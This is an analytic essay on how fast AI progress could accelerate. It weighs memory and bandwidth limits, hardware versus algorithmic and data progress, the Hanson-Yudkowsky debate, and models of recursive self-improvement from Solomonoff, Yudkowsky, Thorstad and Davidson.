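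For agents that work for hours, memory capacity can run out before anything else. *WAR* (2026) reports that one long request's memory use can grow to tens of gigabytes. The H100 in the earlier example has only 10 gigabytes to spare, so it couldn't hold one such agent. Adding chips makes room for the agents, but fewer agents can share each reading of the model's parameters, so bandwidth also becomes a tighter limit.

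Ma and Patterson review recent trends in language models and reach much the same conclusion. Long contexts and long chains of reasoning mainly need memory capacity and bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need both, plus fast delivery of small messages between chips. Only diffusion models, which produce all their tokens together and then refine them, mainly need arithmetic.

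### A tighter limit that can loosen suddenly

If a takeoff consists largely of AI agents doing AI research, it will depend heavily on memory, because the agents think by writing tokens and improve through reinforcement learning. In that case, if memory bandwidth per dollar really grows at 5.6% a year, the argument that steady hardware progress limits how sudden a takeoff can be is stronger than the FLOP trend suggests. Bandwidth particularly limits how fast a single agent can think. A larger budget buys more agents but speeds up each one much less, which matters when research has to happen in sequence.

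Memory has improved slowly partly because chip designers have chosen to spend most of their effort on peak arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers could give up some peak arithmetic for a better balance between arithmetic and memory. Designers will have a reason to do so if memory becomes what customers care about most.

The roofline model also implies that hardware can improve in steps that FLOP per dollar would not show. When a new design removes one bottleneck, usable performance rises until another one limits it. Nvidia's H200 has the same FLOP/s as the H100, but Epoch AI notes that it has 76% more memory. With the 70-billion-parameter model and 1-gigabyte caches, an H200 has room for 71 users instead of ten. Even if its memory were no faster than the H100's, it would generate about 1,700 tokens a second in total instead of 420, a fourfold gain for this job with no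 increase in FLOP/s.

Linking chips can do the same. If eight H100s share one copy of the model, they have 570 gigabytes left for caches, and each chip's output rises about sevenfold, to 3,000 tokens a second. Linking more than eight adds at most another 12%. But a model ten times larger barely fits on nine chips, and linking 72 instead, the number in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, raises each chip's output about fifteenfold, and then arithmetic becomes the limit. These estimates leave out the time chips spend exchanging messages, so real gains would be smaller.

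Training runs show a similar effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that connecting H100 servers with links 4.5 times as fast would raise the largest efficient run from about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 10³⁰. The faster links also remove a second bottleneck, because they let developers cut the model into pieces small enough to stay in the fast memory on each chip. In their simulations of hypothetical hardware, cutting latency tenfold raises the limit fivefold, and linking every chip at NVLink speed raises it twentyfold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold. They call this last case perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

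A jump can be no larger than the gap between the current hardware limit and the next one. For a chip that serves one user, that gap is about 300-fold, which equals fourteen years of progress at Epoch AI's 49% a year and would easily count as a ten-year discontinuity. For a chip that serves 100 users with short conversations, it is only threefold. Ordinary training typically reaches 20% to 70% of peak arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's 2023 report, so removing every delay would speed up existing runs by a factor of between 1.4 and 5. The largest jumps are therefore possible where hardware is least busy, but developers have strong reasons not to leave expensive chips underused.

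Memory speed has so far improved in moderate steps. Ma and Patterson list six generations of high-bandwidth memory from 2013 to 2026, with each stack 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as the one before. Some proposed designs would bring larger changes. High-bandwidth flash would hold about ten times as much data as today's stacks at a similar speed, so a much smaller group of chips could hold a giant model. But flash takes far longer to start delivering data and wears out with repeated writing. It could store a model's parameters, which don't change while the model runs, but not the caches, which change with every token.

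### Tracking each kind of chip separately

A single trend line works reasonably well while nearly all AI runs on similar chips, but less well once chips have different bottlenecks. Groq and Cerebras built chips that keep data in fast memory on the chip itself. Groq's can move 150 terabytes a second, about 45 times as much as an H100, without any high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's count of shipped bandwidth leaves out both companies, and a chart of high-bandwidth memory would miss their progress. However, these chips have limited memory capacity. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory.

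FLOP/s is also becoming harder to compare across chips, because some are built around larger basic operations that do more with each piece of data. Usable performance also depends on how the owner runs the chips. A data center can get more work out of the same chips by using one group to read prompts and another to write answers.

A more fine-grained approach would forecast each type of chip separately. For GPUs, on-chip-memory designs, and chips that do arithmetic inside or beside their memory, forecasters would record what currently limits performance: the design itself, the process of designing and manufacturing it, or the way customers use it. They would then estimate how much removing that limit would raise performance. This would give warning of jumps in performance that a single average shows only after buyers have switched to the new chip.

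The drawback of following every design in depth is that it could easily be more work than a small research group can do, and many of the designs will never sell in large numbers. Forecasting each design separately also gives analysts more chances to find a dramatic jump in a product that hardly matters. Weighting by sales, as Epoch AI does for prices, avoids that problem but is slow to show changes. For forecasts up to about 2028, a GPU trend supplemented by memory and link speeds is probably good enough, since GPUs and their close relatives are likely to remain dominant until then. Over longer periods, the choice of architecture could matter more than the slope of any existing trend.

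## Has AI progress been limited by hardware or by ideas?

Steady hardware progress can restrain a takeoff only if hardware limits AI progress. Some researchers think it has, because once enough computing power is cheap, somebody soon works out how to use it. Others think AI lacks the right algorithm, and that faster chips help little without it.

### Two accounts of what was missing

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves at the same pace as the machines available to AI researchers. To estimate how fast a machine would have to be to match the brain, he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He then scaled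 this up to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected machines costing around $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

The hardware forecast was good. An Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. This comparison makes the forecast look a little better than it was, because an 8-bit operation does less than a typical instruction and the price excludes the rest of the server.

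Moravec was further off about how much computing power learning would take. He expected developers to train robots on factory computers with perhaps a thousand times a robot's own power. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine a thousand times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need more than six years to do that much computation, and later models have taken far more.

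His evidence came from AI's early disappointments. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding shrank while research groups multiplied, so the typical AI program was still running at about 1 MIPS. Chess programs kept improving during this period because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity. After 1990, the computing speed available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

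In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that this proved much. He asked why, if hardware sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. He also pointed out that many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those problems needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those.

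In Moravec's toy model, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so it arrives in year 20. Firing all but ten researchers and giving those ten supercomputers would bring the date forward to year 14, but only if ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, which Moravec doubted. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more of it.

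Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer often grouped with Moravec as a believer in hardware, gave ideas a larger role in his forecast than that grouping suggests. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he expected the hardware for a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to cost about $100,000 by 2005. But researchers would first need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could come at any time from 1986 to 2035. If the theory came in 2035, the hardware would have been available at that price for thirty years.

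Some people still think that ideas are what limits AI progress. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky held a much stronger version of this view in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if somebody knew how to write it. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. He suggested that around ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, might separate the AI of the time from something superhuman. A small project that found them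 could pull far ahead without buying much hardware.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a counterexample to the idea that a few key insights are enough for a runaway lead. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse in 1968. But his tools didn't make his own team radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

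Hanson expected AI to come from cheaper computing, but also from many small improvements and a vast stock of accumulated knowledge, which he called content. He thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

One reader who scored the debate's predictions about fifteen years later put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly because of compute. AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was an image-recognition network that owed its success largely to GPUs, because they let its designers train a far larger network. The compute used in AI training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Hanson also did better in predicting that AI designs would converge and that developers would easily reuse each other's improvements. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson admired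 and Yudkowsky thought hopeless.

Other readers disagreed with the scoring. One suggested comparing two scenarios, sending a shipment of H100s back to 2008 and sending back only the research papers on modern language models. The papers might well have helped more, since people who knew what to build could have got a long way on the hardware they had and would soon have bought more. Yudkowsky has said that today's dependence on huge amounts of compute reflects the limits of human researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. That claim is hard to refute because nobody can measure undiscovered algorithms. The record since 2008 is therefore much better evidence about AI progress with human researchers than about what a much better researcher could do.

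A laptop can run a useful language model, so another objection was that perhaps thinking takes little computation and only finding the right program is hard. But the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and training them took far more computing power than a laptop has.

The evidence on the importance of content is mixed. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, which seems to support Yudkowsky's view. But Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself, while language models, which are more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

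### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg connected takeoff to the question of what limits AI progress. They began with an argument, which they attributed to Moravec, Solomonoff and others, that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. According to this argument, computing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI will probably follow within another two decades.

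Critics mostly attack the claim that software will follow. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, asked what happens to takeoff in each case. If hardware is the limit:

1. Developers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine.
2. That AI uses nearly all the hardware a large project can pay for.
3. Little hardware is left over for extra copies, or for a faster or larger version.
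4. At the start, the intelligence explosion can therefore grow only about as fast as hardware does.

If ideas are the limit:

1. Hardware passes the level that a human-level AI needs and keeps improving while researchers search for the algorithm.
2. When somebody finds it, large projects own far more hardware than one such AI needs.
3. They can run many copies, or a much faster or larger version, right away.
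4. The explosion can be sudden.

Sandberg thought there was fairly strong evidence at the time that a lack of ideas was limiting AI progress. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Some discoveries also have to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't replace 1,000 people working for ten. He concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff, that pessimists should expect a late, sharp one, and that a late but smooth takeoff is hard to defend.

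It can still be defended, most simply by arguing that the hardware itself will arrive late. A thousandfold improvement in price-performance takes 12 years at 78% a year but 49 years at 15%, and estimates for recent decades include both rates. Human-level AI could also need much more compute than estimates of the brain's computing power suggest. In 1998, Sandberg told Moravec that his figure for the brain might be a hundred times too low.

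A deeper problem is that hardware and ideas can substitute for each other. If ability depends on effective compute, a developer whose algorithm is a hundred times less efficient can reach the same ability with a hundred times as much hardware. As hardware gets cheaper, cruder methods become good enough. The first human-level AI would then use a crude method and about all the hardware its developer can afford, however long better ideas take to arrive. Sandberg's argument for a sudden takeoff therefore requires an idea that no affordable amount of hardware can replace.

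Takeoff could also be late but smooth if Hanson is right that AI needs thousands of small insights and a lot of accumulated knowledge. Developing it may take a long time, but systems that are nearly good enough will already be in wide use and running on the available chips when the last insights and knowledge arrive.

Hardware won't necessarily be scarce if human-level AI arrives early, which weakens the case for a gradual takeoff. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so even a developer that can barely afford to train the first human-level AI could run many copies afterwards.

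### Dividing up past progress

Grace found in 2013 that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the improvements were mostly small and added up to a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that the sample probably overstates typical progress, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

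Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-millionfold over roughly the same period. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms accounted for 38% of the growth in effective compute, close to the 40% in Davidson's slides.

These numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI compared several estimates of software progress, meaning the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given ability. The central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and the error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a model used, few benchmarks stay useful for long, and many of the statistical models assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Correcting that last assumption could make the progress in one estimate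 up to nine times slower.

The author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the split looks like this:

| Software progress per year | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% |
| 10-fold | 59% |
| 50-fold | 71% |

Either one could therefore have contributed more. And most of the compute share reflects higher spending, not better hardware.

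Not all software progress comes from new insights, either. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it should have risen about a millionfold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain, but better training data might. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading for this reason. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate synthetic examples with other models and pay for large amounts of expert data.

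Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch using different combinations of the best-known public model recipe and the best-known public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score twelvefold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better model design.

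These training runs were tiny, and both results could change at larger scale. Careful filtering may help big models less, because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Patel and Han also think the new designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to show that benefit.

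Still, if better data drove most AI progress, the record looks much like what Hanson expected. Training data accumulates slowly as many people and companies collect, clean and write it. This work doesn't require deep insight or, in principle, better chips. Epoch AI adds that AI improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

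### Innovations that pay off only at scale

All these splits assume that a method that saves half the compute in a small run will also save half in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the fraction saved by the most important innovations changes with the size of the run.

They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped parts for older versions to see how much more compute it needed. Most swaps made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

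Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. In both, the removable part of the prediction error fell as a power of training compute, but at different rates:

LSTM: error above floor ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error above floor ∝ C^(−0.093)

An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one. Replacing the Transformer's newer parts with older ones barely changed the slope of its scaling curve.

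Gundlach and colleagues also examined a correction to how developers split compute between a larger model and more text. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended putting most extra compute into model size, but researchers at DeepMind later showed that size and data should grow together. The mistake hardly matters in small training runs but wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

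| Innovation | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress combined might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

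However, the extrapolation is very long, since the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 2023 run. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way gives a total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The difference might also be smaller if somebody tuned LSTMs as carefully as the industry has tuned Transformers. An earlier version of the paper gave a total above 20,000, and Epoch AI based its discussion on that figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive, which is too strong for experiments this small. But the basic idea is plausible, and the Transformer's advantage grows in the measurements as well as in the extrapolation.

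If it is right, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a modern model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Measured in the compute an LSTM would need, effective compute grows about 4.4-billion-fold. How much of this comes from algorithms depends on which change the developer makes first:

| Order of changes | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute | Algorithms' share |
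|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithms, then more compute | 20-fold | 220-million-fold | 13% |
| More compute, then new algorithms | 3,360-fold | 1.3-million-fold | 37% |

The share is again measured in orders of magnitude. The rows differ by a factor of about 170 only because the developer has both the new algorithm and the large computer.

This is also why software can seem to progress when nobody is inventing anything. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of ever larger models with the same design increases its lead over an LSTM by about 63% a year, but makes no progress compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the paper's earlier figures, calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that slower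 progress came from the Transformer.

The Transformer gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It was one insight, and it accounts for 72% of the measured gains, counted in orders of magnitude. That fits Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few deep insights much better than Hanson's view that it comes from thousands of small ones. But most of the Transformer's value appeared only as developers bought more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even a large algorithmic advance would not have its full effect until enough hardware was available.

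Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage at 2017 levels of compute was about 77-fold. Effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, so the jump equaled 1.9 years of progress, which is large but nowhere near a ten-year discontinuity. If nobody had found the Transformer until 2023, switching to it would have given a 352-fold advantage, or 2.5 years of progress. This is consistent with Shulman and Sandberg's mechanism, in which waiting makes the eventual jump bigger, but the six-year delay adds only about eight months of progress.

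An idea whose advantage grows with scale may also be unlikely to go undiscovered for long because, as Forethought points out, it becomes easier to notice as experiments get larger. If nobody had discovered the Transformer earlier, somebody would surely have found it by 2026, when even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

The exception would be an algorithm that does worse than existing methods in small runs but better in very large ones, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. Researchers who screen ideas in small experiments would discard such an algorithm. Its advantage could stay undiscovered for years while the hardware to exploit it accumulated, until some developer risked trying it at full scale.

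## How can steady hardware growth go with a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff can happen without a hidden algorithm or any other surprise, because steady trends in hardware, spending and software multiply into much faster growth than any one of them produces alone. All three could also speed up smoothly once AI systems do the research behind them.

### Three steady trends multiplied together

The cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. With the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold.

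Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary widely, but several are close to threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about threefold a year by dividing the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both estimates along with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because the price of running a model and the compute needed to train one can fall at different rates.

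Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress of about 60-fold per year in reaching an ability that another model already has.

To turn these rates into a takeoff time, we also need a distance. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. With spending and chip prices on their current trends, that would take:

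| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2-fold | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 16-fold | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 52-fold | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 310-fold | 1.6 years |

Falling chip prices alone would take 23 years. With threefold software progress, the three trends together would take just over three years, even though none of them accelerates. If chip prices stopped falling, the wait would be only about seven months longer.

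These times are probably too short if AI doesn't help. Spending would have to grow 66-fold in 3.3 years, which may be impossible. The software rates also measure how fast developers become more efficient at matching existing abilities, and progress toward new abilities may be slower.

### The shrinking doublings

Each rate has stayed constant so far, but the trends come from the work of people, who think at about the same speed every year. AI researchers running on the hardware they improve would think faster as it got better.

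Solomonoff put this into equations in 1985. He assumed that the price of computing halved every four years thanks to the work of the computer science community. Once there were enough AI researchers to match that community, he reasoned, the price would halve every two years. In his model:

yearly increase in c = R × x

yearly growth rate of x = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. A is 0.173, which gives a four-year doubling when c is 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, measured by how much of the original human community it could match at the starting price. Solomonoff's main example was $10 million a year at a time when machines equal to the whole community cost $100 million, so R is 0.1. Solving the equations for that case gives:

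| Years | Research community | Computing per dollar | Computing per dollar on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5.5 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 6.6 |

Both quantities reach infinity after about 11 years. The curve has no jumps, and for the first five years an observer might easily mistake it for a faster than usual stretch of the old trend. More money shortens the time to infinity, but far less than proportionally. Raising R a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, cuts it from about 21 years to four and a half.

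Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He pointed out that computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. But he still thought the research community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The best-known version of the argument uses faster researchers instead of more of them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and quotes it from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates it with the usual figure for Moore's Law. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes 18 months of research. When the researchers themselves run on computers, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months of work in 9 months. The one after that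 takes 4.5 months, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under three years instead of fifteen. The researchers experience no acceleration, because every doubling takes 18 months of their own working time.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

1. Research is the only input. Chip research also needs equipment, experiments and money, and faster thinking doesn't speed these up.
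2. Every doubling takes the same amount of research.
3. Factories add no delay. If each new generation took six months to manufacture, no doubling could ever take less than six months.
4. Faster chips make each researcher think faster. Yudkowsky notes that the trend in the speed of single processors broke down in 2004, and later chips have improved mostly by doing more things at once. A better chip may therefore provide more researchers rather than quicker ones, which helps less when discoveries have to happen in sequence.

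Yudkowsky suggests a rough test of the first assumption, which is whether researchers leave their equipment idle. Most laboratories close at night, so their researchers must be limited more by their thinking than by their instruments. Astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would mainly frustrate them more. AI developers run their chips day and night, which makes AI research similar to astronomy and is a problem for this argument.

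Yudkowsky has largely given up on the hardware version of the argument. By 2013 he expected Moore's Law to play little part in an intelligence explosion, because an AI could improve its algorithms or spread to existing computers much sooner than factories could deliver new chips. He still expected AIs doing research to make faster progress than the trend set by human researchers.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

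*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is mainly about a more general quantity, which Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better. Growth sustains itself if each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and dies out if each round leads to a smaller one.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A change of well under 1% separated the two cases,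 and nobody could have predicted the faster doubling by extending the line on the chart recorder. Fermi avoided it because he understood how neutrons behave.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI and describes three scenarios. With a return below one, progress fizzles because even millions of brilliant AI researchers find little new. With a return slightly above one, the world economy gradually speeds up as AI takes over more of its work. With a return well above one on investments that pay off quickly, AI progress explodes. New chip factories pay off slowly, like the late neutrons, so whether this happens depends largely on how far AI can improve without them.

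The reactor example shows why a smooth past curve is weak evidence about what happens after its cause changes. It doesn't establish which scenario is right, and Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing prices continued at the same rate past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion human brains' worth of computing. Kurzweil suggested off the cuff that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the abilities of the minds improving them. The trend would then continue, but only by a remarkable coincidence.

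Yudkowsky compares his point to the Lucas critique in economics. For years, high inflation had gone together with low unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by tolerating more inflation, people came to expect it and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the behavior that produces a pattern, because the pattern may not survive a change in policy. Replacing human chip designers with AI would be a much larger change than the Fed's change in policy.

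Hanson objects that hidden quantities such as "returns on cognition" are far too easy to invent. He prefers measured trends and concepts that have already proved useful in familiar cases. This is a fair complaint about a theory with no numbers, and Yudkowsky concedes that his model makes only vague predictions. But measured trends don't clearly favor a slow takeoff either. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry to estimate the next such transition. He estimated that the changeover would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

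### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the second assumption, that each doubling takes the same effort. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In semiconductors, the research needed for a given rate of progress grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns, and even a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

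Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have assumed very fast growth without good evidence. Bostrom, for example, has a model in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This requires improvements to get easier as the AI gets smarter. Bostrom supports that by supposing that research effort stayed roughly constant while Moore's Law held, but research effort actually rose eighteenfold. Models that predict infinite growth also have a poor record. A famous one from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

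Thorstad is right about Bostrom's assumption. But the semiconductor record does surprisingly little damage to the shrinking doublings. The period from 1971 to 2014 contains about 21 doublings at one every two years, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If researchers double in speed each time, each doubling still takes only 1.14 ÷ 2, or 57%, as long as the last:

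18 ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 42 months

The whole series then takes 42 months instead of 36. The table adds some less favorable cases.

| Assumption | Second doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, steady trend | 18 months | 15 years |
| AI researchers, every doubling equally hard | 9 months | 3.0 years |
| Each doubling takes 14% more research | 10.3 months | 3.5 years |
| As above, but doubling the hardware speeds up research only 1.41-fold | 14.6 months | 6.9 years |
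| Each doubling takes twice as much research | 18 months | 15 years |

For AI researchers to stay on the old trend, as Kurzweil suggested, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the one before. In the past, the research needed per doubling of chip performance has grown much more slowly than that. It could start growing that fast, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The calculation also treats all research effort as thinking that AI could speed up, but part of the eighteenfold increase was spending on equipment. Given the semiconductor record, the main objection to the claim that doubling times would shrink is therefore that other inputs, such as experiments and factories, could slow progress.

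Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer with a calculation. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, steady exponential growth in hardware can't produce an intelligence explosion. At least one measure of AI progress fits this pattern. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown exponentially.

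However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Epoch AI's index rose by only 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning, but it rose more than twice as fast after developers introduced reasoning models, even though chip prices had hardly moved in the previous year and a half.

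The claim Thorstad disputes, that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is also more extreme than a fast takeoff. He allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to more modest advances. Ten doublings need a long run of good luck, but two or three might be enough to take AI from assisting usefully with research to doing nearly all of it.

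### Davidson's model of gradual automation

The shrinking doublings begin when AI replaces human researchers all at once. Davidson's 2023 model lets AI take over the work bit by bit, and also includes money, chips and factories' limited pace. Its main inputs were:

| Input | Best guess in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Training compute for AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
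| Training compute for AI that can do 20% of them | 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Share of tasks AI can automate when investors "wake up" | 6% |
| Growth of hardware research spending after that | 17% a year |
| Growth of software research spending after that | 25% a year |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative hardware research | 5 |
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative software research | 1.25 |

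The tasks are pieces of work rather than whole jobs, and they are weighted by their economic value in 2020. A plumber's job includes cognitive tasks too, such as working out what is wrong with a pipe.

The 10,000-fold gap between the two levels of AI is little more than an educated guess. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more increases of that size might close the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggests a gap of only about 100-fold. Davidson considered anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

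In each time step, the model does the following:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. This determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. Human workers move to the tasks that are left, so more research gets done.
4. The extra research improves chips and software, and a richer economy spends more on training.
5. The next training run is larger, and AI can do a few more tasks.

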